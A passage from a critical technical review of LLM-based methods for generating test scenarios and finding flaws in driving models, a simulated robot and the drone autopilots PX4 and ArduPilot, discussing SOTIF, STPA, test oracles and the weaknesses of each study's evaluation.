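| Changing lanes | 57.1% | 24.2% |
| Going straight | 73.3% | 46.6% |
| Turning | 80.0% | 42.8% |

The average fell from 71% to 40%. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any test against attackers that the ego vehicle hadn't encountered in training, so it may have learned the behaviour of these particular attackers. They also don't check how many of the remaining crashes were avoidable. In some scenes, a car tailgates from half a metre away, and the ego vehicle could probably do little if that car failed to brake.

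Before the ego vehicle was trained, the average crash rate was 8 percentage points higher than with an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues ran on the same data. This compares two complete systems, so it doesn't show what the LLM contributed. Zhang and colleagues tested the LLM's part separately, on only six scenes, and had a GPT model grade the descriptions. The full system scored 80 out of 100, compared with 65 when the LLM had only examples and instructions to reason step by step. The grade covers criteria such as how closely the description matches the request and whether the code should run, but not whether the scene exposes a weakness in the driving software.

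### SERA: from failure logs to training clips

SERA, described in *From Failures to Fixes* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2025), first runs a driving model through routes in CARLA and logs its mistakes, such as running a red light or leaving the route, with their coordinates. Llama 3 8B then reads the logs and extracts "failure patterns", such as late braking near intersections.

SERA then looks for suitable training material in a collection of 1,000 existing driving clips. A program describes each clip in words, based on its weather, time of day, location and events. The relevance of a clip s is its average similarity to the failure patterns p₁ to pₙ:

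r(s) = [ φ(s, p₁) + … + φ(s, pₙ) ] / n

An average can favour clips that match every pattern weakly. With three patterns, a clip that scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 has a relevance of 0.37 and ranks below one that scores 0.4 on all three, even though the first may be the only good example of the pattern it matches. In a step called reflection, the LLM therefore checks whether the selection covers all the patterns and replaces redundant clips. The driving model then gets a short round of further training, called fine-tuning, on the final selection.

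Xia and colleagues tested four driving models on the 220 routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark. The table shows the percentage of routes that three of them completed without a serious mistake. The fourth, a very simple model, completed none before or after.

| Model | Without fine-tuning | Random clips | Matching clips, no reflection | Full SERA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 8.12 | 6.85 | 7.52 | 9.58 |
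| VAD | 8.51 | 7.10 | 7.90 | 9.89 |
| TCP | 22.34 | 20.00 | 21.20 | 23.92 |

The gains from full SERA are about three more routes out of 220. Xia and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error, so chance could explain a gain of this size for any one model. The methods rank in the same order for all three models, which suggests that the choice of clips matters. But fine-tuning on random clips, or on matching clips without reflection, made every model worse. Much of SERA's lead over random selection therefore comes from avoiding the harm that fine-tuning can do.

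The clips used for repair are separate from the 220 test routes, so the models didn't train on the test. However, Xia and colleagues name no other routes for collecting the failure logs, so SERA probably chose its clips based on failures on the same routes that later determined the score. This is a milder problem than training on the test routes, but it can still inflate the gains. They could have collected failures on half of the routes and measured the improvement on the other half.

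SERA does more analysis than LLM-Attacker or PCASim because it identifies the situations in which a model fails instead of only counting collisions. But a pattern such as "runs red lights at intersections" doesn't identify the cause, since the log entry would be the same whether the model missed the light or recognised it and drove on. Clips of cars stopping at red lights might help in either case, so SERA could repair a model without anyone finding the defect. The developers would then have only the test results to show whether the repair had worked, and three extra routes out of 220 are weak evidence.

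## Generating scenarios from safety requirements: the York framework

LLM-Attacker and SERA search for ways to make a driving model fail. Safety engineers usually start instead with a written statement of what the vehicle must never do, and a test is useful to them if its result counts for or against that statement. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, University of York, October 2026) presents a system of LLM agents for this kind of work. The framework generates scenarios from a description of the system under test and its requirements, simulates them, and uses the failures as evidence for a safety assessment.

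### Hazards without a malfunction

Carmakers have long followed ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions such as a dead sensor or a programming error. But a camera can work as specified and still miss a pedestrian standing in front of a low sun. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448, covers such hazards. In the standard, the weakness is a "functional insufficiency" (Hodge and colleagues write "functional gap"), and the circumstances that expose it are a "triggering condition".

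A triggering condition often combines several factors. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the triggering condition for a missed object includes both the object and whatever prevents the detector from detecting it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. In the camera example, neither the pedestrian nor the sun would cause the failure alone. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises the standard for defining its central terms circularly, but the basic idea is clear enough to use.

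The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers try to move scenarios out of area 3 by discovering them, and out of area 2 by improving the vehicle or restricting where it may drive. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. The standard requires statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low. A tool that finds a hundred new crash scenarios moves them into area 2, but engineers can't estimate the remaining risk from its results unless they know how often such situations occur.

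Engineers present the results in a safety case, an argument backed by evidence. They break a claim such as "the robot avoids collisions" into smaller claims, until each one can be supported directly by evidence such as test results. For cars that use machine learning, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as PAS 8800, describes properties that can support such an argument. It gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, such as an LLM that writes the tests.

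### Finding hazards with STPA

A safety case needs a list of hazards, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is an established method for producing one. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Finally, they work out why each one might happen.

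Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, gives the example of a computer that shifts a car into park while it is moving. The handbook distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the drone that follows a walker through a wood, they might apply to the command "stop and hover" like this:

| What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The command is missing | The drone flies on although there is a trunk ahead |
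| The command is given | The drone stops in the path of another drone close behind |
| The timing is wrong | The command comes when the trunk is already too close |
| The duration is wrong | The drone sets off again before the walker has cleared the path |

In the fourth step, the analysts might suspect that the command is missing because the vision software mistakes thin trunks for shadows. This gives a scenario generator a specific scene to build (thin trunks in patchy light), a failure to look for and a suspected cause. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) used STPA in this way to look for triggering conditions. Of its 103 scenarios, 55 could involve a triggering condition. The rest mainly concerned faults in control units and networks, which fall under ISO 26262.

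Hodge and colleagues don't use STPA. They object that it can produce a great many scenarios, few of which are edge cases (rare situations at the limits of what the system should handle). They present their framework as a supplement.

### A robot in a round room

The system under test is a simulated ground robot in a circular room. Numbered tiles line the wall, and the robot has to visit them in ascending order without hitting obstacles on the floor. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controls the robot's movements. The robot senses obstacles with seven lidar (laser ranging) beams, none of which points backwards. The room has five fixed obstacles, and each scenario adds 1 to 10 more, along with 1 to 20 tiles.

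The prompt contains four "knowledge bases". The first describes the environment, including the sizes of the room and obstacles. The second describes the robot, the third lists the system requirements, and the fourth gives the task, which is to write four varied scenarios that would challenge the robot. The requirements in the paper's appendix are mostly rules for a valid layout, for example that no obstacle may cover the starting point. The actual safety requirement, zero collisions, is in the safety case but not in the appendix list.

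Qwen3-Coder writes the scenarios in JSON, four at a time because it made formatting errors in longer batches. A program checks the format, and a different model, Nemotron 3, criticises each scenario. Hodge and colleagues chose a second model because Qwen showed confirmation bias when it reviewed its own work. Qwen then revises the scenarios, the program checks them again, and the Unity simulator runs each one 50 times because the robot's choices are partly random. All of this runs on one laptop, so a company doesn't have to send confidential designs to a cloud provider.

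A fixed rule then decides what to generate next. The program asks for a variation of the current scenario ("exploit") if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the robot succeeded in at most 45 of the 50 runs
- it had more than 24 collisions in total
- it visited less than 75% of the tiles on average

Otherwise the program asks for something new ("explore") and gives Qwen short descriptions of recent scenarios to avoid.

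Using ordinary code for this decision is sensible, but the thresholds are odd. The robot completes about 41 of 50 runs in an average random scenario, so even a typical layout can count as worth exploiting. Yet a scenario with 20 collisions would not qualify if the robot still reached its tiles, even though the requirement allows no collisions.

Hodge and colleagues define a triggering condition formally. For a scenario θ that runs until time T,

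TC(θ) = 1 if g(t) < 0 for some t between 0 and T, and 0 otherwise

where g measures how well the robot meets a safety requirement. If it must stay 0.5 metres from obstacles and comes within 0.3 metres, g is −0.2 and the scenario counts as a triggering condition.

This definition identifies failed scenarios, whereas ISO 21448 refers to a specific condition within a scenario. If a layout has ten obstacles and twenty tiles, someone still has to find out which of them contributed to the failure. The definition also labels a scenario "known safe" whenever its value is 0. That label is too strong for a robot that acts partly at random, because even if all 50 runs go well, the true failure rate could be almost 6% (at 95% confidence).

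### Harder scenarios, or just fuller ones?

Hodge and colleagues compared the agents with two random generators. Each method produced 512 scenarios, for 25,600 runs. Both random generators used 1 to 20 tiles. The robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs with the generator that placed 1 to 10 obstacles, and in 79.6% with the one that placed 5 to 10. In the agents' scenarios, the robot succeeded less often than with either random generator, collided more often and took longer routes.

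The agents covered less of the space of possible layouts. They tended to place obstacles along the eight main compass directions, often in circles, lines, arcs or diamonds. They used every tile position, but usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles. Hodge and colleagues regard the narrower coverage as a trade-off for targeting edge cases and recommend using both methods together.

The preference for full rooms weakens the comparison. Each extra tile gives the robot another chance to get stuck or touch the wrong tile. If each tile carried a 2% risk of ending the run, the robot would complete 82% of runs with 10 tiles but only 67% with 20. A random generator that always placed 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been the obvious baseline, and it might have done just as well as the agents.

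An ordinary search algorithm would have been another useful baseline. Each layout is a short list of numbers, much like the box layouts in the drone competition, where the only program that used an LLM came last. Hodge and colleagues cite an evolutionary search that generates similar obstacle courses for industrial robots but don't compare their agents with it.

The success rate is also a poor measure of safety. A run counts as a success if the robot reaches the last tile, even if it collides with something on the way. In one scenario, the robot succeeded in 43 of 50 runs but collided 144 times.

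The simulator also scores the robot with rewards, and these results were mixed. The typical reward was higher in the agents' scenarios than in the random ones, but more of the agents' scenarios had extremely low rewards. Hodge and colleagues want to investigate this further. They noticed that the agents sometimes turned a difficult scenario into an easy one when asked to vary it.

The higher typical reward may come from the number of tiles and have nothing to do with difficulty. The robot earns one point per tile, and the agents usually place 20. An easy scenario with 20 tiles is worth almost 20 points, while one with 10 tiles is worth at most 10.

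The extremely low rewards probably come from runs where the robot got stuck. The worst scenario averaged −105.8 points per run, with 89 collisions in 50 runs. At one point each, the collisions would subtract less than two points per run, and the other penalties at most about four more. The simulator presumably repeats the collision penalty for as long as the robot pushes against an obstacle. This fits the observation that a boxed-in robot keeps pushing until the obstacle moves or time runs out.

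### What the prompt and the checks contributed

Hodge and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt. Without the description of the environment, Qwen produced obstacles of size 4.0, above the maximum of 3.0. Without the description of the system, it put obstacles on the robot's starting point. The trial was small and they report no error rates, but it suggests that the model uses the descriptions.

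They didn't report removing the critic or the simulator feedback, so the experiment can't show whether either helped. This is a pity because the feedback loop is the framework's main idea. Qwen might have found equally difficult layouts just by writing 512 scenarios from the original prompt.

Some scenarios contained more than 10 obstacles despite the prompt, the critic and the format check. The format check only tests whether the fields exist and have the right type, so it accepts any number of obstacles. Hodge and colleagues suggest adding a limit. Without one, a failure in a room with too many obstacles is weak evidence of whether the robot is safe under the conditions its designers specified.

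### From a cluster of descriptions to a cause

Qwen writes a short description of every scenario. To find triggering conditions, Hodge and colleagues propose grouping the scenarios with bad results and looking for common themes in their descriptions. They demonstrate this on the three scenarios with the lowest rewards and contrast them with the one with the highest:

| Description, shortened | Reward | Collisions | Timeouts | Wrong tiles |
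| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense cluster near the start | −42.9 | 144 | 2 | 5 |
| The same, refined to have fewer obstacles near the start | −105.8 | 89 | 15 | 7 |
| Fewer obstacles near the centre | −40.2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Obstacles block the most direct routes | 19.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude from the first two scenarios that dense clusters near the starting point are a triggering condition. But the second scenario appears to be a revision of the first, so the two hardly count as independent evidence. The revision was supposed to clear a corridor at the start, which should have reduced timeouts if the dense cluster had made the robot get stuck. Instead, timeouts rose from 2 to 15. The layouts may differ in other ways, or Qwen may not have made the change it described. In either case, the description is a poor guide to the cause.

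The third scenario fits even less well. The robot starts in the centre of the room, so there should have been relatively few obstacles near the start, yet the scenario produced one of the three lowest rewards. The description of the easiest scenario also sounds difficult. Qwen wrote these descriptions before anyone ran the simulation, so they record the intended scenarios. They are useful as hypotheses about what might go wrong, and a theme that recurs among failures is worth investigating. But calling it a triggering condition would at least require knowing how often the same theme occurs among the successes.

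The paper's "hazard discovery report" attributes the timeouts to "search space saturation" and a deadlock in the "local planner". But the robot as described has no planner that searches for a path, because a neural network picks each movement directly. The diagnosis seems to belong to a different kind of robot. The report's other entry attributes collisions to the lack of a rear-facing lidar, which is plausible and easy to test by adding one. However, the entry also describes the blocked tiles as having a gap narrower than the robot. If that gap is the only way in, the robot could not reach the tile, and the best it could do would be to stop safely. The simulation has no separate outcome for a safe stop.

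The simulator could have recorded the robot's actions and surroundings during each run, but Hodge and colleagues didn't keep these logs because of their size, so nobody can check which obstacle the robot hit or what its sensors detected beforehand. Keeping logs of a few failed runs per scenario would have taken much less space. The team plans to collect logs in future to explain what went wrong.

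Even a complete log might be consistent with several explanations. As with the earlier systems, one can decide between them by changing one factor at a time, which is why *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) starts with a single triggering condition per scenario. Here, one could move only the cluster and repeat the 50 runs. Finding the faulty code, which is the purpose of HINT, would be a further step, and a neural network may have no single faulty line.

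In a safety case, the results show that this robot violates its requirement of zero collisions, since one reproducible counterexample is enough. They are much weaker evidence of why it fails, and they can't show that it would be safe after a repair.

### From the round room to the road

We can learn almost nothing about cars or drones from the robot's failures, because its obstacles are static and nobody else moves through the room. The robot also trained with five randomly placed obstacles of size 1.0, but the tests used up to ten, each up to three times that size, so some failures were to be expected.

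The procedure could be easier to transfer, since the JSON format could also describe weather or moving objects. Hodge and colleagues have not tried this yet, and realistic traffic would bring back the problems of the earlier systems, such as vehicles that don't react. Simulating traffic would also take longer. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, needed 20 to 25 seconds to simulate a 30-second scenario in CARLA. At that speed, 25,600 runs would take six or seven days on one simulator.

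Chandra Shekar and Arab start from scenario descriptions based on a hazard analysis and risk assessment, the procedure that ISO 26262 prescribes for finding dangerous situations and setting safety goals. Each description specifies the actors, the conditions, the event that creates the danger and a range for each parameter. An LLM turns it into Python code for CARLA. Of 200 generated scenarios, 94.2% had correct syntax and 91.5% matched the description. Doing the hazard analysis before generation has an advantage over York's order, because an engineer knows which hazard a scenario is meant to test before seeing the result.

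The evaluation is less convincing. Chandra Shekar and Arab report 100% coverage of five parameters, including the car's speed and the pedestrian's, but this means only that each value occurred at least once. The parameters have 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 values, so nine well-chosen runs would reach 100%. There are 15,120 possible combinations, and their 1,024 runs covered at most 7% of them. They also report testing 87% of the "critical" combinations but don't list them.

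In one of Chandra Shekar and Arab's results, a car collides with a pedestrian, but the smallest distance between them is 30 metres. They rate the scenario as low risk and cite the large distance as a sign that the car braked early. They should have looked more closely, because it is more likely that either the collision or the distance is wrong, or that the car hit something else. Starting from a hazard analysis doesn't prevent such mistakes at the end of the process.

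### Who checks the hazard analysis

If an LLM also performs the hazard analysis, anything it omits will be missing from every scenario built on that analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) describes an LLM tool for STPA designed to limit this problem. The LLM proposes the hazards, the controllers and their commands. A program then creates a table with an empty entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the LLM must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. Using a program to list the combinations is a good choice because LLMs can lose track of long lists. But the program only covers the controllers it receives. If the LLM omits a drone's ground operator, the table will have no entries for the operator's commands and will still look complete.

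Further checks look for vague words such as "adequate", unverified standards and missing evidence. Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself, which led to rules such as logging every LLM call and recording the exact model version. These records help a reviewer retrace how an entry was produced, but not judge whether it is correct. In a separate test, the researchers gave the LLM 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a standard. With 21 specific rules for safety analysis in the prompt, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made practically no difference.

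The results depend heavily on the choice of model. Tetteh and colleagues had five models analyse a car's emergency braking, a drone's automatic landing and a medical infusion pump. GPT-4o found an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 found 183. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. It's unclear from the counts alone which list is better, because the longer one may contain hazards that the shorter one misses, or it may repeat the same few in different words. No safety engineers have independently scored the analyses yet, and Tetteh and colleagues say a qualified reviewer must remain involved. With Claude Sonnet 4, that reviewer would have to read an average of 183 entries per system and also identify any missing hazards.

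## Impossible Mission Finder: testing stated hypotheses about drone autopilots

*Mission (Im)Possible*, by Liang, Li and colleagues, presents Impossible Mission Finder (IMF), which uses LLM agents to look for mistakes in the drone autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot. The agents read the source code, write down a suspected mistake, and build a simulated flight that should expose it. With Tetteh and colleagues' STPA hazard analysis tool, by contrast, a reviewer has to judge each suspected hazard by reading it.

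IMF looks for logic flaws. A program with a logic flaw keeps running but does something its users didn't intend, often because two modules use different values of the same quantity.

### Bugs that leave the drone in the air

Most known autopilot bugs don't bring the drone down. In *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Taylor, Boubin and colleagues (2021) examined 277 bugs that the developers of PX4 and ArduPilot had fixed. They classed 183 as "semantic", meaning that the code violated users' expectations without misusing memory or sensors. Only 24 of the 183 led to a crash or a loss of control, and 81 had no symptoms at all. Since somebody had noticed all of these bugs, less noticeable ones may be even more common among those still in the code.

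In one of the semantic bugs, ArduPilot received an altitude above sea level and treated it as a height above the launch point. At a launch site 300 metres above sea level, a drone ordered to fly at 350 metres above sea level would fly 350 metres above the site instead of 50.

IMF's main example is a flaw in PX4 that also concerns altitude. PX4 stores a "home" position, normally the launch point, and a mission can give each waypoint's height relative to it. Suppose home is 100 metres above sea level and the next waypoint is 20 metres above home. PX4 calculates a target of 120 metres. While the drone is on its way, the operator corrects the home altitude to 95 metres. The drone still flies to 120 metres, but PX4 now checks for its arrival at 95 + 20 = 115 metres.

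If H₀ is the old home altitude, H₁ the new one and h the waypoint's height above home, the drone reaches its old target with an apparent error of

|(H₀ + h) − (H₁ + h)| = |H₀ − H₁|

If this difference exceeds the arrival tolerance, the check fails no matter how precisely the drone flies. PX4 calculates a new target only when it registers an arrival or when the mission changes, and it can't register the arrival because the target is out of date. The drone stays near the waypoint and never begins the rest of its mission. The design fault is using both altitudes at once, since either would be defensible on its own.

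### What a fixed oracle can see

A collision check would pass this flight, since the drone is stable and hits nothing. A time limit on the mission would expose the problem, but only in a test that changes the home altitude midway, and few people would think to write that test.

Fuzzers can try unusual combinations of commands, but they also need an oracle to identify bugs. *ADGFUZZ* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) uses three. It reports a bug if the vehicle crashes to the ground, keeps moving away from its target for several seconds, or stops sending the regular "heartbeat" signal that shows its software is running. All 87 bugs it found were of these types because it can't detect any others. A drone that hovers near its waypoint with a steady heartbeat would probably trigger none of the three.

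An older fuzzer has more specific oracles. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021), in *PGFUZZ*, wrote 56 policies for drones and other robotic vehicles in temporal logic. One example is

□ (temperature > 100 °C → failsafe = on)

which means that whenever the engine is hotter than 100 °C, the emergency mode must be on. The fuzzer searches for inputs that break a policy. It found 156 bugs, including one that lets ArduPilot release its parachute while the drone is climbing. Developers acknowledged 106 of them. The method works well for rules that somebody has thought of and formalised. It could catch the home-altitude flaw too, given a policy that a drone at its waypoint must move on to the next one.

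IMF has an LLM write the rule for each suspected flaw. Liang and colleagues conclude that none of the existing fuzzers could have found the kinds of flaws IMF found. They base this on how the fuzzers work and don't report running them on the same code, so it is unclear how many of IMF's simpler findings a fuzzer with a few extra policies would also have found.

### Following one command through the code

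Ground stations control PX4 and ArduPilot through MAVLink, a protocol with commands such as "set home" or "change altitude". One command can affect many parts of the autopilot. To detect the home-altitude flaw, for example, an LLM needs both the code that sets the target and the code that checks for arrival. IMF therefore uses a conventional program to extract a "slice" of the autopilot's code for each command. The program starts where the command enters the autopilot, follows its data from function to function, and collects the code it reaches.

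This is harder in PX4 than in ArduPilot. PX4's modules mostly exchange data through named topics, which one module publishes and any other module can subscribe to. No function call connects the two modules, so someone reading the code one file at a time can easily miss the connection. IMF's program matches publishers and subscribers by topic name. It also uses a hand-made list of the different names a command has in different modules.

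Liang and colleagues first tested the idea on the home-altitude flaw alone. They gave four LLMs either a hand-made slice of the code or the full source files of the two modules involved, three times each. GPT-5.4 found the flaw every time with the slice, and smaller models sometimes found part of it. No model found it in any trial with the full files. They reported simpler problems instead, such as integer overflow, where a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it.

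The difference is striking, but the test covers only one flaw, and the people who cut the slice already knew what was wrong. Isolating the two conflicting pieces of code is a large part of finding the flaw, and IMF has to cut its slices without knowing where the flaw is.

In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues ran the agent that looks for flaws on five groups of commands that had earlier bug reports, once with the automatic slices and once with only ordinary tools for searching and reading files.

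| Autopilot | Suspected flaws with slices | Suspected flaws without slices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PX4 | 28 | 17 |
| ArduPilot | 23 | 22 |

The slices made a difference in PX4, where data travels through topics, but hardly any in ArduPilot, where direct function calls are easy to follow. This fits the idea that the slices help by connecting distant pieces of code. However, the table counts suspicions, and Liang and colleagues don't report how many were correct. The eleven extra suspicions are useful only if enough of them are real flaws. Newer LLMs may also handle whole files better.

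### From a suspicion to a simulated flight

The "auditor" agent reads the slices and writes each suspected flaw as a hypothesis. For the home-altitude flaw, the hypothesis would be that if the home altitude changes during a mission, PX4 will not register that the drone has reached its waypoint. The auditor can open other files and look up which variables two commands both affect, since some flaws appear only when commands interact.

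A filter then sets aside hypotheses that the simulator can't test. Many commands control cameras, winches or grippers. A simulator can show that the autopilot accepted the command "open the gripper", but not whether a real gripper would open.

For the remaining hypotheses, a "tester" agent writes a Python program that acts as the ground station. It uploads a mission, starts the flight and sends the commands that should reveal the flaw. Liang and colleagues built a simplified set of functions for this because one incorrect field in PX4's own test tools can silently invalidate a test. Before the flight, an LLM checks that the test matches the hypothesis.

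On a random sample of 50 hypotheses, the tester produced a valid test at the first attempt for 36 (72%), within two attempts for 43 (86%) and within three for 46 (92%). A test counted as valid if it had correct syntax, passed the LLM's check and ran, whether or not the flaw appeared. In three of the four remaining cases, the check rejected the tests, for example because the hypothesis required a malformed message and the tester had used functions that send only well-formed ones. In the fourth, the test was sound, but the connection to the simulator timed out.

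The log analyser checks the flight log for the behaviour the hypothesis predicts. This agent uses GPT-OSS-120B, while the other two use GPT-5.4. It always tracks position and velocity, and an LLM selects the other log entries needed to judge the hypothesis. The analyser then goes through the flight in order and keeps a running summary of the drone's state. It calls the LLM only after at least ten changes in the tracked values, which cuts the number of calls by 97%. It stops when it finds the predicted behaviour or reaches the end of the log.

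### From 428 hypotheses to 105 flaws

Liang and colleagues ran the whole system on both autopilots.

| Step | Removed | Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor states hypotheses | – | 428 |
| The filter sets aside those that simulation can't decide | 235 | 193 |
| The log analyser rejects those it sees no evidence for | 46 | 147 |
| Two experts reject false reports | 40 | 107 |
| The experts merge two pairs of duplicates | 2 | 105 |

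The simulator could not test the 235 hypotheses in the second row, so they have not been refuted. They make up 55% of the total, far more than the log analyser and the experts removed together.

The figures for the tester and the log analyser are not quite consistent. If the tester fails on 8% of hypotheses, about 15 of the 193 should have ended without a usable test, but the analyser's 46 rejections and 147 reports account for all 193. The tester may have had more attempts in the main run, or the 46 may include hypotheses that never got a usable test.

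The 105 flaws, none of them previously known according to Liang and colleagues, fall into four categories:

| Category | Flaws | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty handling of command inputs | 57 | PX4 accepts a negative radius for a circular flight area |
| Departures from the MAVLink protocol | 11 | PX4 also reads a setting for leaving a holding pattern as a compass heading |
| Inconsistent state while running | 29 | PX4 switches to "hold" but flies on to the next waypoint |
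| Safeguards that don't take effect | 8 | Some commands can send a drone towards restricted airspace without a check |

More than half are input errors, which are usually simpler than the home-altitude flaw. A program that sends every command with negative, fractional and missing values might find many of them without an LLM, if someone defined which values the autopilot should refuse.

The 29 cases of inconsistent state are the best argument for IMF's approach, and they can be dangerous. In the flaw listed above, an operator may pause a mission because of an obstacle ahead, but the drone continues towards it while the mode display shows that the drone is holding its position.

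Whether some findings count as flaws depends on how the autopilot should behave, which its developers are best placed to judge. For example, PX4 pushes a drone back when it enters a no-fly zone. In a narrow corridor between two zones, PX4 can push the drone into the zone behind it, then forward again. Each reaction is reasonable by itself, and a developer might call the behavior a flaw or say the corridor is an unsuitable place to fly. Liang and colleagues do not report how many of the 105 findings the developers have accepted.

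### Fifty logs, with and without a hypothesis

Liang and colleagues tested the log analyser separately on 25 faulty and 25 healthy logs. Including healthy logs is an important improvement on AutoSimTest's test, which couldn't measure false alarms because its seven logs were all faulty. They ran the analyser once with and once without the auditor's hypothesis, and also ran DronLomaly, an older anomaly detector.

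Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of faulty logs that the method caught. With the hypothesis, the analyser raised 22 alarms, of which 19 were correct, so its precision is 19/22 = 86%. It missed 6 of the 25 faulty logs, so its recall is 19/25 = 76%. F1 combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | Faulty logs caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
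| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log analyser with hypothesis | 19 | 3 | 86% | 76% | 0.81 |
| Log analyser without hypothesis | 18 | 11 | 62% | 72% | 0.67 |
| DronLomaly | 4 | 15 | 21% | 16% | 0.18 |

Giving the analyser the hypothesis hardly changed how many faulty logs it caught, but cut the false alarms from 11 to 3. Without a hypothesis, the LLM has to check the flight for anything abnormal. Drones brake, climb, turn and change modes for many legitimate reasons, and the LLM can flag most of these as suspicious. With the home-altitude hypothesis, it only has to check whether the drone reached its waypoint after the change and failed to move on, so it can ignore a sharp turn earlier in the flight.

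The hypothesis serves as an oracle for a single test because it defines in advance which behaviour would count as a failure, so the log can be used to disprove it. The descriptions that York's framework grouped after its runs were much harder to disprove, because nobody had said what should happen if they were right.

An F1 of 0.67 is no better than the score of a program that raises an alarm for every log, which would catch all 25 faulty logs (100% recall) but also raise 25 false alarms (50% precision). Without a hypothesis, the analyser raised an alarm on 44% of the healthy logs, so some of its 18 correct alarms were probably also raised for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

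DronLomaly's result is weak evidence about anomaly detectors in general. Shar, Minn and colleagues (*DronLomaly*) designed it to detect problems that affect a drone's physical stability. A neural network predicts the drone's next states, and the detector raises an alarm when the actual states differ, as Tan, Minn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*. When a drone hovers steadily at the wrong moment, the detector has no instability to detect. In its developers' evaluation, it reached a recall of 0.968 and a precision of 0.963, according to the programme of the software engineering conference APSEC (2022).

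Oddly, though, DronLomaly raised an alarm on 15 healthy logs and only 4 faulty ones. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so the two groups of flights probably differed in other ways. Some of the healthy logs came from the autopilots' own public tests. One of PX4's tests disables a motor, and a flight like that looks abnormal even when the autopilot handles it correctly.

Tan and colleagues' own detector would have been a stronger baseline. It combines 44 readable rules with five simple learning methods, and it caught 94% of anomalies from six types of fault with a false-positive rate of 2.3%. They also worked out with drone operators that a delay of more than two seconds between a command and the drone's response should count as an anomaly. A rule like that might detect, without an LLM, that a drone has ignored a pause command.

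### How far the false-alarm figure carries over

The analyser raised three false alarms in 25 healthy logs, a rate of 12%, but it did much worse in the main run. Of the 193 hypotheses it judged, the experts confirmed 107, so at most 86 were false. The analyser reported 40 of the false ones as flaws, so its false-alarm rate was at least about 47%.

The healthy logs in the experiment were probably easier for the analyser to judge than those in the main run, where the tester had designed every flight to provoke the predicted behaviour. The healthy logs came from public tests that were not made to check any hypothesis, and Liang and colleagues don't explain which hypothesis the analyser received with each log. If it was an unrelated one, the predicted behaviour would rarely have appeared.

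In some of the 40 reports that the experts rejected, the auditor had misunderstood the protocol and mistaken a valid special value for an invalid one. The autopilot accepts such a value, as the hypothesis predicts, and the analyser correctly finds this in the log, but the behaviour isn't a flaw. Because the oracle itself is wrong, reading the log more carefully won't catch this kind of mistake.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, recommends asking what one would cite to defend an oracle's verdict. For a departure from the MAVLink protocol, one can cite the protocol. For some of IMF's other hypotheses, the only support may be the LLM's own idea of how an autopilot should behave. Experts can inspect that idea because it is written down, which is an advantage over an LLM that only answers "abnormal", but the idea could still be wrong.

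In other false reports, the analyser mistook a normal transition for a lasting failure, although later log entries showed that the drone had completed the action in time. The analyser stops as soon as the predicted behaviour seems to appear, which may cause this error. It would be easy to test whether reading the whole log before reporting a flaw helps.

IMF therefore still needs experts to review its reports. They read 147 reports with their logs and rejected 27% of them because the flaws described didn't exist. This is far less work than checking 428 hypotheses by hand, but a developer who skipped the review would spend time on those false reports.

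### The flaws nobody counted

The 76% recall covers only the log analyser, and only flaws that IMF had already found. All 25 faulty logs come from replays of flaws found in the main run, so the analyser had detected each one before, yet it missed six in the replays. Either the flaw didn't recur, which is plausible for flaws that depend on exact timing, or the LLM classified similar evidence differently the second time.

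If the analyser missed real flaws at the same rate in the main run, the 107 confirmed reports would be 76% of about 141 real flaws, so around 34 of the 46 rejected hypotheses would have been correct. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only 25 logs, which are compatible with anything from about 11 to all 46. Liang and colleagues describe an expert review of only the 147 reports. Reviewing the 46 rejected hypotheses as well would have added about a third to that work and shown how many were correct.

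IMF examines how the autopilots handle commands and missions, but not sensor drivers or low-level motor control. Even within that area, the 105 flaws could be most of those present or a small part, because nobody knows how many the auditor overlooked.

Researchers could test the system by planting known flaws and counting how many it finds. Mughal and Bilal found that only 13 of their 83 studies checked an oracle with deliberately inserted faults. For autopilots, researchers could put old, fixed bugs back into the code, as Taylor and colleagues did with five sensor bugs. An LLM may have seen the public bug reports in training, so new flaws of the same kinds would make a fairer test.

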